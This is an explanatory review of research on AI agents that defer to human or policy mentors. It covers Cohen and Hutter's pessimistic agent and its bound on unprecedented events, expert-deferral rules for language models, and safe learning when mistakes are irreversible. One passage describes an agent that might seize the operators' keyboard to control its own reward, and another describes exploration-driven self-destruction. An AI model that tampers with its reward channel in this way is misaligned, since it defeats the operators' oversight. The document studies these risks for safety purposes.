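In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) worked with models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Their program predicts how far the robot's next action is from what an expert would do, and asks for help when the predicted distance exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, they run whole tasks at each candidate value and count the failures. They accept a value only if a robot with a true failure rate above the allowed limit would be very unlikely to fail so few times. For example, a robot that fails 20% of the time would have ten or fewer failures in 100 runs only about 0.6% of the time. Among the accepted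 values, they pick the one that leads to the fewest requests for help.

The method met its target success rate in 11 of 12 settings and reached 78.9% against a target of 80% in the other. For one of the three models, average success rose from 62.8% to 72.0%, although the robot asked for help at 49% of its decision points. Asking just as often at random moments gave only 65.5%, so the timing accounts for most of the gain. The "expert" was another trained policy, which is easier to consult than a person. On the longest tasks the targets were only 35% or 40%, which is reasonable for measuring progress in robotics but too lax for limiting accidents.

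*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) uses conservative Q-learning, an offline method from Kumar and colleagues, to train a robot to decide when to ask for help. The robot explores tunnels while a remote operator supervises. At each step it earns 1 point if the explored area grows and loses 1 if it doesn't. It earns between 6 and 11 points for a request that leads to useful help, and loses a point if nobody answers and it then makes progress alone. The robot's pessimism about actions poorly covered by its training data and its requests for help both serve to explore the tunnels faster.

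*PACT* (2026) makes the trade-off explicit with a score for household helpers, which divides accuracy by 1 plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right 80% of the time without asking scores 0.80. One that is right 95% of the time but asks a question every five steps ranks lower, at 0.95/1.2, or 0.79. The score doesn't account for how serious the prevented mistakes are, so a question that prevents a fire counts the same as one about which mug to use.

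### Pessimism about a language model's answers

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of combining pessimism with deferral purely for performance. A language model answers a stream of questions, and the system either accepts each answer or sends the question to a human expert, who is always right. The system finds out whether the model's answer was correct only if it asks the expert. Experts are slow, so a queue of questions can build up.

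The system groups answers by how confident the model seems. In the experiments, the model answered each question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed. The system has to learn how accurate the model is at each level of confidence. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review by the expert, and 0.03 per round for every question in the queue.

If we ignore the queue, the system should ask the expert whenever the model's accuracy is below 75%, because the expected loss from accepting its answer is then above 0.25, the loss from asking. Suppose the true accuracy at some level is 70%, so that asking is always right. A greedy rule, which treats the average accuracy so far as the true accuracy, starts with no data and sends the first question to the expert. If the model's answer was correct, which happens 70% of the time, the average is now 100%. The greedy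 rule then accepts every later answer at that level, so the system gets no more expert verdicts there and loses an expected 0.05 more per question than it would by asking.

Saketos and colleagues' rule uses a pessimistic estimate instead. After $n$ reviews with an average accuracy of $\hat h$, it takes the lowest accuracy $q\le\hat h$ that satisfies

$$n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat h,q)\le \log T+\log\log T$$

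where $T$ is the total number of questions and $\mathrm{kl}$ measures how poorly a true accuracy of $q$ would explain an observed average of $\hat h$. With 100,000 questions, a single correct answer leaves the estimate at practically 0. If every review came back correct, it would take 49 of them for the estimate to pass 75%. At a true accuracy of 70%, the chance of 49 correct answers in a row is about one in 40 million.

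The experiments tested three small language models on three sets of questions, ranging from grade-school mathematics to medical exams. Regret is the extra cost compared with a policy that knows the true accuracies. After 100,000 questions, averaged over 100 runs, the pessimistic rule's regret was between 100 and 452 across the nine combinations, while the greedy rule's was between 426 and 2,520. The greedy rule's regret grew in proportion to the number of questions. Saketos and colleagues proved that the pessimistic rule's regret grows at most with the square root of that number, up to logarithmic factors, and that no rule can do much better in the worst case.

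The greedy rule's results depended heavily on luck. With one model on competition mathematics, it deferred on 15% to 31% of questions across runs, and its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658. Runs that deferred less generally had higher regret. The luckiest run's regret was far below the pessimistic rule's average of 299, because the pessimistic rule's extra checking adds to its regret. A less cautious version of the pessimistic rule had lower regret on average than the original, with regrets between 35 and 159.

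An offline penalty keeps the hospital robot from learning about the passage, but in Saketos and colleagues' system, pessimism about the model's answers helps the system learn because it sends more questions to the expert. Being pessimistic about the model is the same as being optimistic about the value of asking. Without a queue, the system's rule is nearly identical to an existing algorithm that assumes the model has the highest plausible error rate.

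*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar rule using optimism. Its system consults an expert when the expected reduction in error is worth more than the fee, and it estimates the expert's value optimistically while it is still learning. Cohen and Hutter's agent also compares a pessimistic estimate of its own prospects with what it expects from its mentor, so this kind of comparison is not unique to safety work.

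Under engineering conservatism, a system has no reason to ask for help once the penalty for asking is high enough. Saketos and colleagues varied the penalty for a review in a simulation where each error carried a penalty of 2. With no penalty for reviews, the system deferred 49% of questions and 90% of the final answers were right. At a penalty of 1, it deferred 19% and accuracy fell to 80%. At a penalty of 3, it never asked, and accuracy was 68%. Its regret was zero in that case because never asking was the best policy. The system also has to accept the model's answer when the expert's queue is full, whatever the question is about.

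A hospital robot built this way would stop asking the porter for help once the porter's time was worth more than avoiding the robot's mistakes. It would also have no reason to accept a correction it hadn't asked for.

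## The pessimistic agent and its guarantee about events that have never happened

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent must sometimes hand over control even if its performance suffers, unlike a robot that asks for help only to do its job better. Cohen and Hutter also proved an upper bound on the probability that the agent ever causes an event that has never happened before. The bound holds even for events that nobody has described to the agent. The guarantees for offline penalties and for KnowNo include no comparable bound.

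### How the agent chooses an action

The agent starts with a possibly infinite list of world-models and a probability for each. The true world has to be on the list. At every step the agent does the following.

1. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
2. It ranks the models from most to least probable.
3. It keeps models from the top of the ranking until they cover more than a share $\beta$ of the total probability. The designers choose $\beta$, which lies between 0 and 1.
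4. It works out the value of each policy in each model it has kept. The lowest of these is the policy's pessimistic value.
5. It picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

If $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t$ is the set of models it keeps at step $t$, the chosen policy is

$$\pi^{\beta}_t=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t}V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$$

In a robust Markov decision process, an imaginary adversary can pick the worst transition probabilities separately for each state and action. The pessimistic agent instead judges a policy by a single model from start to finish, and that model must also account for everything the agent has seen.

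Suppose the hospital robot has three world-models. In the "clear" model, the service passage is empty. In the "trolleys" model, the passage has trolleys in it, but the robot can get round them. In the "cable" model, driving through cuts the power to the ward above, and the hospital withdraws the robot for good.

| World-model | Posterior | Value of the passage | Value of the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
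| Clear | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Trolleys | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Cable | 0.02 | 0 | 0.6 |

At $\beta = 0.95$, the clear model isn't enough on its own, so the agent adds the trolleys model and stops at a total of 0.98. The passage is worth 0.9 in both models, and the robot takes it. At $\beta = 0.99$, a total of 0.98 is too low, so the agent adds the cable model too. The passage then has a pessimistic value of 0, and the robot takes the corridor.

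An agent that averaged over the three models would value the passage at 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.88 and take it. At $\beta = 0.99$, the robot stays in the corridor and gives up an expected gain of 0.28. A performance engineer who trusted these probabilities would have no reason to accept that loss, so here caution meant to improve the score and caution meant to prevent an accident lead to different choices.

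Once the cable model is in the set, its exact probability makes no difference. The robot would avoid the passage just as firmly if the model had a probability of 40%. The safety proof relies on the fact that any model with a probability of at least $1-\beta$ is sure to be in the set, because the probabilities of the models that the agent leaves out always add up to less than $1-\beta$.

### When the agent asks the mentor

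On its own, the robot at $\beta = 0.99$ would never find out whether the passage is safe, because trips along the corridor don't change the probabilities, so it needs somebody else to take the passage first. The agent therefore also keeps a list of mentor-models, which are policies the mentor might be following, and updates their probabilities whenever the mentor chooses an action. To decide whether to ask, it does the following at every step.

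1. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their current probabilities. Statisticians call this Thompson sampling.
2. It works out $X$, the value of following that mentor-model in that world-model.
3. It compares $X$ with $Y$, the pessimistic value of its own best policy, plus a random positive number $Z$. If $X > Y + Z$, it lets the mentor choose.
4. If $Y = 0$, it lets the mentor choose regardless of $X$. Cohen and Hutter call this the zero condition.

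Suppose the robot is sure the porter would take the passage, and $Z$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. At $\beta = 0.99$, $Y$ is 0.6. With probability 0.98 the robot draws a model in which the passage is worth 0.9, so $X$ is 0.3 above $Y$. $Z$ is below 0.3 in 15% of cases, so the robot asks on about 15% of its steps. At $\beta = 0.95$, $Y$ is 0.9, so the robot never asks.

If the porter then steers the robot through the passage and the lights stay on, the cable model has made a false prediction and its probability drops to zero. From then on the robot uses the passage without asking the porter. A more pessimistic robot therefore asks for help more often at first, but the answers rule out the models that made it ask.

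Comparing $X$ with $Y$ is meant to improve the agent's score, like the rules engineers use to decide when help is worthwhile. Under the zero condition, however, the agent hands control to the mentor whenever every policy open to it has a worst case of no reward. It does so even if the mentor seems unlikely to do better, and without considering how much of the mentor's time this takes.

The designers also have to keep every real reward at or above some small positive amount, so that the agent considers zero reward possible but never sees it. This prevents the zero condition from recurring forever. In a forum post about the Cohen and Hutter agent, Cohen points out that breaking this rule would undermine the performance results but not the safety results.

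### How well the agent performs

The main performance result is that the agent's own policy is eventually at least as good as the mentor's. With $\mu$ for the true world and $\pi^m$ for the mentor's policy, the following holds with probability 1:

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\Big[V^{\pi^{\beta}}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi^m}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\Big]\ge 0$$

The probability of asking the mentor also falls to zero over time, and the zero condition occurs only finitely often. These results hold for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, provided the true world and the mentor's true policy are both on the agent's lists.

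Cohen and Hutter argue by contradiction. Suppose the mentor's policy looked better than the agent's by some fixed margin on infinitely many steps. The agent would then keep asking the mentor, with a probability that stayed above some fixed level, so it would see the mentor's policy in use again and again. Every model that stayed in the top set would come to predict the results of that policy correctly, and the policy's pessimistic value would rise to its true value. Since the agent picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value, it would do at least as well by itself, contradicting the assumption.

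The results don't establish how long this takes. The theorem shows only that the probability of asking falls to zero, which is weaker than the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's summary, in a reply to Cohen's post, that the agent asks only finitely many times. If the probability of asking were $1/t$ at step $t$, it would fall to zero while the expected number of questions grew without limit.

The performance result also compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current situation. Suppose the robot cuts the ward's power in its first week and earns the minimum reward from then on. A porter who took over at that point would earn the minimum too, so the robot would still count as matching its mentor. The result therefore does not protect against an early disaster.

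*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a successor to the pessimistic agent. The paper proves that over $T$ steps, the number of steps on which this successor falls noticeably short of its best mentor grows hardly faster than $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, that would be about 10,000 of the first million steps.

In a small example from the 2020 paper, the agent outdoes a mentor that chooses between two actions, heads and tails, by tossing a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5, so the mentor averages 0.75. Cohen and Hutter had wondered whether the agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor as $\beta$ approached 1. They proved that, whatever the value of $\beta$, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half, so an observer who keeps count will eventually be able to tell it from a fair coin.

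### The theorem about unprecedented events

In the safety result, an event $E$ is a set of histories, each ending in an action. The event happens when the history so far, together with the action just taken, belongs to the set. "The robot enters the service passage" is an event, and so is "the robot makes a third delivery in a row while the fire alarm is ringing".

Cohen and Hutter set a limit on computing time and memory, and the agent's list contains every world-model that can run within it. The theorem covers every event that a world-model can check for while staying within the limit. Designers therefore need only an upper bound on the computing time and memory needed to recognise a disaster, not a definition of it. Cohen's forum post gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead".

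They call the result the Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem. For any event $E$ of this kind,

$$P\big[\text{the agent's own action ever makes } E \text{ happen for the first time}\big]\;\le\;\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

- $1-\beta$ is the share of probability that the agent may ignore when it looks for the worst case.
- $w(\mu)$ is the probability that the agent gives the true world at the start.
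- $c_E$ compares two starting probabilities. It is the probability of a certain altered copy of the true world, divided by the probability of the true world itself. It is smaller for events that take longer to describe.

As $\beta$ approaches 1, the right-hand side falls to zero, so in the limit either the mentor causes $E$ or, almost certainly, $E$ never happens. In Shah's illustration, the agent will very probably never press the big red button unless it has seen the mentor press it.

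A corollary applies this to the event "the agent takes an action the mentor would never take". If a program can check for that event within the limit, with a high enough $\beta$ the agent will almost certainly never cause it. The coin-flip agent doesn't contradict this, because its mentor picks heads half the time.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof uses $\mu_E$, an altered copy of the true world. The copy behaves exactly like the true world until $E$ happens and gives zero reward from then on.

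1. **The copy is on the list.** A program for $\mu_E$ runs the program for the true world and also checks at each step whether $E$ has happened. Both parts fit within the computing limit, so the agent gives the copy some probability at the start.

2. **The data can't rule it out.** As long as $E$ has not happened, the copy and the true world have given the same probability to everything the agent has seen. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both by the same factor, and the copy's probability stays at $c_E$ times that of the true world.

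3. **The true world rarely loses much probability.** One divided by the true world's probability behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, because its expected value after the next observation equals its value now. A gambler who starts with £10 and can't borrow has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £1,000, since otherwise the game would be profitable on average. In the same way, a true world that starts at 0.1 has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 0.001.

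4. **The copy stays in the top set.** If the true world keeps a reasonable probability, so does the copy. When the copy's probability is above $1-\beta$, the agent can't leave it out.

5. **Causing $E$ then looks worthless.** In the copy, an action that triggers $E$ earns nothing from then on, so any policy that starts with that action has a pessimistic value of 0. If some other policy has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers it. If none does, the zero condition applies and the mentor chooses.

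The agent avoids the passage because it can't rule out a world in which entering it ends all reward. It doesn't need a concept of harm to do this. It also doesn't need to know about the cable, because "the robot enters the passage" is already an event with no precedent.

The copy disappears once the mentor has caused $E$. The next real reward is above zero, which the copy had declared impossible.

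### How much pessimism this takes

The product $c_E\,w(\mu)$ in the bound is the altered copy's prior probability, the probability that the agent assigns to it at the start. The 2020 theorem allows any prior, but Ebtekar and Cohen use a common one that gives a world-model a weight of $2^{-n}$ if its shortest description takes $n$ bits, so each extra bit halves the weight.

Suppose the true world's weight starts at 0.1 and the altered copy takes 20 more bits to describe than the true world. Then $c_E$ is $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. With at least 99% probability, the true world's weight never falls to 0.001, so the copy's weight stays above 0.001 × $2^{-20}$, or about $10^{-9}$. To be sure of keeping the copy in the top set, the designers have to set $\beta$ to about 0.999999999, so that $1-\beta$ is about $10^{-9}$.

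At $\beta = 0.95$ the formula gives a bound of 0.05/($2^{-20}$ × 0.1), or 524,288. No probability exceeds 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at this setting. For more complicated events, $\beta$ must be much closer to 1 before the bound is useful.

| Extra bits to describe the event | $c_E$ | $1-\beta$ for a 1% bound, with $w(\mu)=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about $10^{-3}$ | about $10^{-6}$ |
| 20 | about $10^{-6}$ | about $10^{-9}$ |
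| 50 | about $10^{-15}$ | about $10^{-18}$ |
| 100 | about $10^{-30}$ | about $10^{-33}$ |

Twenty bits is only enough to pick one item from a list of about a million, and a program that recognises a cable in a camera image would be much longer. A starting probability of 0.1 for the true world is also generous, because a world that took 1,000 bits to describe would start at $2^{-1000}$ under a length-based prior.

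Cohen and Hutter suggest that the mentor could control the robot for a long time before the agent takes over, and the probabilities at the end of that period would become the new starting point. The true world's starting probability could then be quite large. This doesn't help with $c_E$, though. The true world and its copy agree about everything that happens while the mentor is in control, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. However much training data the designers collect, an event that takes 20 extra bits still makes the bound a million times weaker.

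The bound gives a level of pessimism that is enough for safety, but a lower level may be enough in practice, and Cohen expects it would be in one important case. Suppose operators type in a learning agent's rewards. The agent might form two hypotheses, one that reward depends on how satisfied the operators are and another that it depends on which keys somebody presses. An agent that gives the second enough weight has a reason to seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that keeps both hypotheses in its top set scores that plan low, because it expects the plan to leave the operators dissatisfied, which would mean low reward under the first hypothesis.

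At $\beta = 0.99$, the hypothesis about satisfied operators needs a probability of only 1% to be sure of a place in the set, which is far easier to reach than $10^{-9}$. But this argument is informal, and Cohen and Hutter advise readers to take the worry more seriously than the reassurance. It also depends on the agent having formed the harmless hypothesis and given it a noticeable probability. The theorem does not require this, because its proof constructs the cautious model.

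The 2026 successor removes one of the two factors. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its world-models also allow a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is a large number. It averages over all its models instead of looking for the worst, and hands over to a mentor whenever the best average it can find is $-1$ or lower. If $p$ is the probability of receiving $-L$ forever, that average is at most

$$1-(L+1)\,p$$

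If $L$ is a million, a probability of two in a million is enough for the agent to hand over. After a long run of good rewards in the corridor, the agent considers a sudden $-L$ there very unlikely, so it acts for itself. In a new situation, it is less sure that $-L$ won't occur.

Ebtekar and Cohen proved that if $L$ is at least $2^{K(E)+C}$, the agent never causes $E$ until a mentor has done so. $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises $E$, and $C$ is a constant that is the same for all events. This threshold doesn't depend on the starting probability of the true world, and the guarantee has no remaining chance of failure. Ebtekar and Cohen describe the 2020 bound as looser because it also depends on how complex the environment is. The required $L$ still doubles with each extra bit needed to describe the event.

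### One setting covers every simple event, including harmless ones

The theorem applies to one event at a time. If each of a million events had a 1% risk, the risk of at least one happening could be close to 100%. But the proof also implies a stronger result, which Cohen and Hutter don't state.

The only step that can fail is the one about the true world's probability, and that step doesn't depend on $E$. In the 20-bit example, there is at least a 99% chance that the true world's probability stays above 0.001 for the agent's entire life. If it does, the altered copy's probability stays above $10^{-9}$ for every event that takes 20 bits or fewer to specify. One value of $\beta$ therefore protects against all these events at once, with a total risk of at most 1%, so designers don't have to guess which simple disaster to worry about.

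The same reasoning applies to harmless events. The robot's first delivery to a new ward and its first trip with two boxes instead of one are both unprecedented. If they are simple enough to describe, the agent will either avoid them until the mentor has done them or ask the mentor.

Some events happen whatever the agent does. Suppose the robot counts its steps, and $E$ is "the count reaches 1,024". Every available action triggers $E$, so every policy has a pessimistic value of 0 and the robot has to call the porter. Step 1,024 isn't dangerous, but the robot can't rule out a world where rewards stop there, which a short program can describe.

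A formula from Ebtekar and Cohen lets us roughly estimate how often this would happen. Apart from a constant, describing the number $t$ takes at most $\log_2 t + 2\log_2\log_2(t+1)$ bits. If we ignore the constant, every number up to about 6,500 takes 20 bits or fewer. An agent pessimistic enough for 20-bit events would therefore hand over at each of its first 6,500 steps, with a probability of at least 99%. For 50-bit events, it would do so for about 700 billion steps, which would take more than 20,000 years at one step per second.

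These calls eventually end because only finitely many step numbers have a short enough description. This is consistent with the proof that the zero condition occurs only finitely often. The safety theorem for the 2026 agent implies the same behaviour, since it requires a handover whenever the current step number has a short enough description.

The early calls to the mentor have some use because the mentor demonstrates the job during them. Cohen acknowledges that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act. He also questions how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust, and thinks it might never become much better than a human. Shah similarly thinks it isn't clear that any method that ignores what people value can both rule out every catastrophe and be useful enough to replace other kinds of AI.

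In the appendix of the 2020 paper, Cohen and Hutter are more hopeful. They tentatively believe that people very often fail to notice patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. If so, an agent at $\beta = 0.99$ could exploit those patterns and outperform its mentor. But at that setting the theorem guarantees nothing for a 20-bit event, and at a $\beta$ high enough to cover such an event, the agent could rely only on patterns that are far more certain.

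Outperforming the mentor may itself be an unprecedented event. Ebtekar and Cohen note that if an outcome requires superhuman performance that no mentor can achieve, their agent will be kept from achieving it too. They suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, if these can be shown to be safe.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem applies only to the action that makes $E$ happen, not to earlier actions. Suppose the robot leaves a trolley against a fire door, and a week later the trolley blocks an evacuation. The theorem doesn't cover leaving the trolley there, because that action didn't complete the event, which is the blocked evacuation.

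Cohen replies that "the agent takes an action that will probably cause $E$ later" is also an event, and it happens immediately. The theorem covers it if it is simple enough. However, a program that checks for a future blocked evacuation has to predict what the whole building will do, which can take much more computing time than checking whether an evacuation has already been blocked. The delayed version may therefore exceed the computing limit that the designers chose. If it takes more bits to describe, it also needs a higher $\beta$.

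The coin-flip example shows how much the theorem's focus on the last action can matter. Let $E$ be "an observer who is keeping count becomes 99% sure that the coin is biased towards heads". $E$ would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice, but it happens with probability 1 when the agent is involved. Yet if $\beta$ is high enough, the theorem implies that the agent's own choice is very unlikely to be the one that convinces the observer, so the mentor must usually toss the decisive head. The agent's earlier choices are mostly responsible for $E$, but the theorem covers only the action that completes it. Likewise, a robot could nearly cause an accident that a porter then completes after taking over.

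Some harms can't be predicted from anything the agent has observed. If the cable is out of the camera's view, the fatal trip looks just like the safe ones until the power fails. No program can identify that trip beforehand from the history, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it. The guarantee does apply once the robot has observed its first power cut. Any action it then took would complete the event "the robot acts after a power cut", so it has to call the porter. Ebtekar and Cohen count this as an advantage of their agent, because the mentor can then take precautions or shut the agent down.

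The theorem also doesn't cover bad events that have happened before. If the porter once steered the robot over a cable and nothing went wrong, the theorem no longer covers driving over cables. "The robot drives over a cable for the second time" is still unprecedented, but this event is slightly more complicated, so covering it requires slightly more pessimism.

For the agent in the 2026 paper, the guarantee covers the $n$-th occurrence of an event as long as $n\log_2^2(n+1)$ is at most $L/2^{K(E)+C}$. If $L$ is a thousand times larger than the first occurrence requires, the agent won't cause any of the first 36 occurrences itself, but the guarantee doesn't cover the 37th or any later one. The guarantee therefore gives no protection against something harmful that the mentor does every day.

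Nobody can run the agent with a rich list of world-models, and an approximation may lose the guarantee even if it asks for help at the right times. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) gives an example of an approximate agent that asks for help exactly when the ideal agent does but chooses a different action when neither asks.

### How this differs from an uncertainty penalty

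An uncertainty penalty and the pessimistic agent both keep the robot out of a passage with no data. The new part is the list of world-models the agent uses. The proof works for any list that includes, for each model on it and each event of interest, a copy of that model in which the event ends all reward. Cohen and Hutter got such a list by including every world-model within a computing limit.

After a robot has made a thousand trips through a passage, an uncertainty penalty is small even on the day a cable lies across the floor, unless the robot's state records cables. The pessimistic agent can still treat the situation as unfamiliar, because its events range over whole histories and "the robot drives on with a cable in view" has never happened. Whether the agent stops depends on whether $\beta$ is high enough for a description of that length. An engineer could get a similar effect by adding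 cables to the state, but would have to anticipate them first.

Later work on safety has not always kept this feature. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that blocks an action if a cautious but plausible theory of the world gives it too high a probability of harm. The guardrail finds that theory by multiplying each theory's posterior by the probability of harm it predicts, then picking the theory with the largest product.

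Suppose the clear and trolleys models each put the risk of harm in the passage at 1%, and the cable model puts it at 100%. Multiplying each risk by the model's probability gives 0.009, 0.0008 and 0.02, so the guardrail relies on the cable model and blocks the trip. As in the 2020 proof, the argument depends on the data rarely providing strong evidence against the true theory. But each theory must also contain a variable that stands for harm, and the designers need a source of data about it, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. The pessimistic agent needs neither the variable nor the data, but as a result it is as wary of a harmless event that has never happened before as it is of an unprecedented disaster.

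The theorem's 1% also applies to the agent's whole life, however many deliveries that includes, whereas KnowNo's guarantee allows a fixed share of tasks to fail, so failures add up as the robot does more tasks. If a hospital group ran 100 robots covered by the theorem, on average at most one would ever be the first to cause the event in its own history.

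## Learning when some mistakes cannot be undone

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent can count as matching its mentor even after ruining its prospects. Other researchers have tried to guarantee good results over an agent's whole life, counting its early mistakes. Their work helps settle whether the risk of catastrophe changes the mathematics of learning or only the size of a penalty.

Suppose the hospital robot earns 0.6 points per delivery in the corridor, and a first drive through the service passage might break a wheel, which would lose it 600 points. Over a million deliveries, that loss is 0.1% of the reward from using the corridor, so the robot risks little by trying the passage. A loss ten times as large would be the same share of the reward over ten times as many deliveries. But if the drive might get the robot withdrawn for good, it could lose all its later reward, and having more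 deliveries ahead wouldn't make that loss a smaller share of the total.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the basic difficulty the Heaven or Hell problem. An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't learn which is which without trying one.

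*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a similar example with two possible worlds. In one, action A gives a reward of 1 at every step, and action B leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the actions are swapped. If the agent chooses A first with probability $p$, its expected regret over $T$ steps is about $(1-p)T$ in one world and $pT$ in the other. At least one of these is $T/2$ or more, so no algorithm has low regret in both worlds. Pessimism doesn't help, because both actions have the same worst case.

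Most theorems about learning avoid this problem. Some assume that the agent can recover, either because it can get from any state to any other or because it restarts after each episode. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a related condition, in which the agent's states settle into the same long-run pattern wherever it starts, so an early mistake can't change its long-run average reward. Other theorems measure regret only from the state the agent has reached, so an agent in Hell counts as successful because no action available there would get it more reward. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low regret by this measure eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random.

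An irreversible error here means a mistake after which the agent can no longer recover high reward. Some permanent changes are not traps in this sense. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of mixing cream into coffee, which people don't mind even though they can't undo it.

### Why a thorough learner ends up destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even asymptotic optimality, a goal easier to reach than low regret, is dangerous. An agent is asymptotically optimal if it eventually does about as well as possible from its current situation, however bad that is, in every environment that a computer program can describe.

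The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no Heaven, meaning no course of action whose value approaches the maximum. Then for any event $E$, with probability 1, either $E$ happens or it becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity to cause it, even with some small fixed probability.

If $E$ is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or left unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They note that even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction, so a real-world agent without any such means would have lost most of its ability to act.

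To see why the theorem holds, suppose the robot has driven through the passage 50 times and never does so again. Some computable world matches everything the robot has seen but gives maximal reward forever after the 51st drive. In that world, the robot would fall short of the best value for the rest of its life, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies to the 52nd drive and every later one. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to try every computable course of action infinitely often, in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. If each try has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has about a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand tries, and it would have to make many more.

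The safety proof for the pessimistic agent relies on the opposite kind of world, one that matches the data but gives no reward after an unprecedented event. No data can rule out either kind of world before the event happens, so an agent can refuse to miss any possible Heaven or refuse to risk any possible Hell, but not both.

The theorem doesn't establish how soon the agent is destroyed, and it need not apply to an agent that maximises expected reward. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent starts out 50% sure that this step will never come. Trying the second action at the start has an expected value of at least 0.59, so the agent explores. If a try at step 100 fails, the agent becomes 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another try then has an expected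 value of at most 0.46, so the agent stops exploring. This agent isn't pessimistic, and it would still take a deadly risk if the odds were good enough.

Cohen and colleagues also describe an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and is more likely to ask the mentor when it expects to learn more. It has the same long-run performance guarantees as the pessimistic agent, and in these too, performance is measured only from the agent's current situation.

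### Keeping the total risk small

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, changed what the agent tries to maximise. Let $\mu_t(x,y)$ be the probability that action $y$ avoids catastrophe in situation $x$ at step $t$, given that none has happened so far. The chance of getting through all $T$ steps is the product of these probabilities, and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's:

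$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

In ordinary learning theory, total regret may keep growing as long as the average per step falls to zero. That standard is too weak when some mistakes cannot be undone. Suppose the robot makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 deliveries, and each mistake has a 5% chance of cutting a ward's power. The average risk per delivery is only 0.05%, but the chance of completing all 10,000 without a power cut is 0.6%. The 2024 paper therefore requires total regret to approach zero as $T$ grows.

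The agent learns to imitate the mentor, which limits how many mistakes it makes. It also asks for help when a situation is too far from any recorded one in which the mentor chose the action it has in mind. This limits how dangerous each mistake can be, provided that an assumption called local generalisation holds:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The left side is the difference in safety between the mentor's action for the current situation $x$ and the action the mentor chose in another situation, $x'$. This difference is at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two situations. If $L$ is 1 and the robot asks whenever the nearest example is more than 0.0001 away, each mistake adds at most 0.01% to the risk, and a hundred mistakes add at most 1%.

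Local generalisation alone isn't enough to avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help on a share of time steps that falls to zero becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as $T$ grows, even if the mentor never would.

The construction represents situations as points on a line divided into many sections. Each section has one perfectly safe action and one slightly risky action, and asking about one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 times in a million steps. It has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, which means about 450,000 wrong choices. With $L=1$, a wrong choice carries an average risk of 0.0025%, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

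The guarantee becomes possible if the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One example is a class with finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations to which its rules can assign two actions in every possible combination. "Use the passage only when the battery is low" belongs to such a class, but a separate arbitrary choice for every section does not. If the class is simple and there is some randomness in which situations arise, the agent's total regret and its share of requests both fall to zero.

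### Earning reward as well as avoiding catastrophe

A robot that never leaves its charging dock avoids most catastrophes but delivers no medicine. The later paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to agents that must also earn reward, in a world where actions have lasting effects and nobody resets the agent. It compares the agent's run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting point. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is $T-1$, nearly all the reward it could have earned.

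At each step, the agent does the following.

1. It predicts the mentor's action in the current state.
2. It finds the nearest recorded state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action.
3. If that state is too far away, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do.
4. Otherwise it takes the predicted action, though it sometimes asks anyway to improve its predictions.

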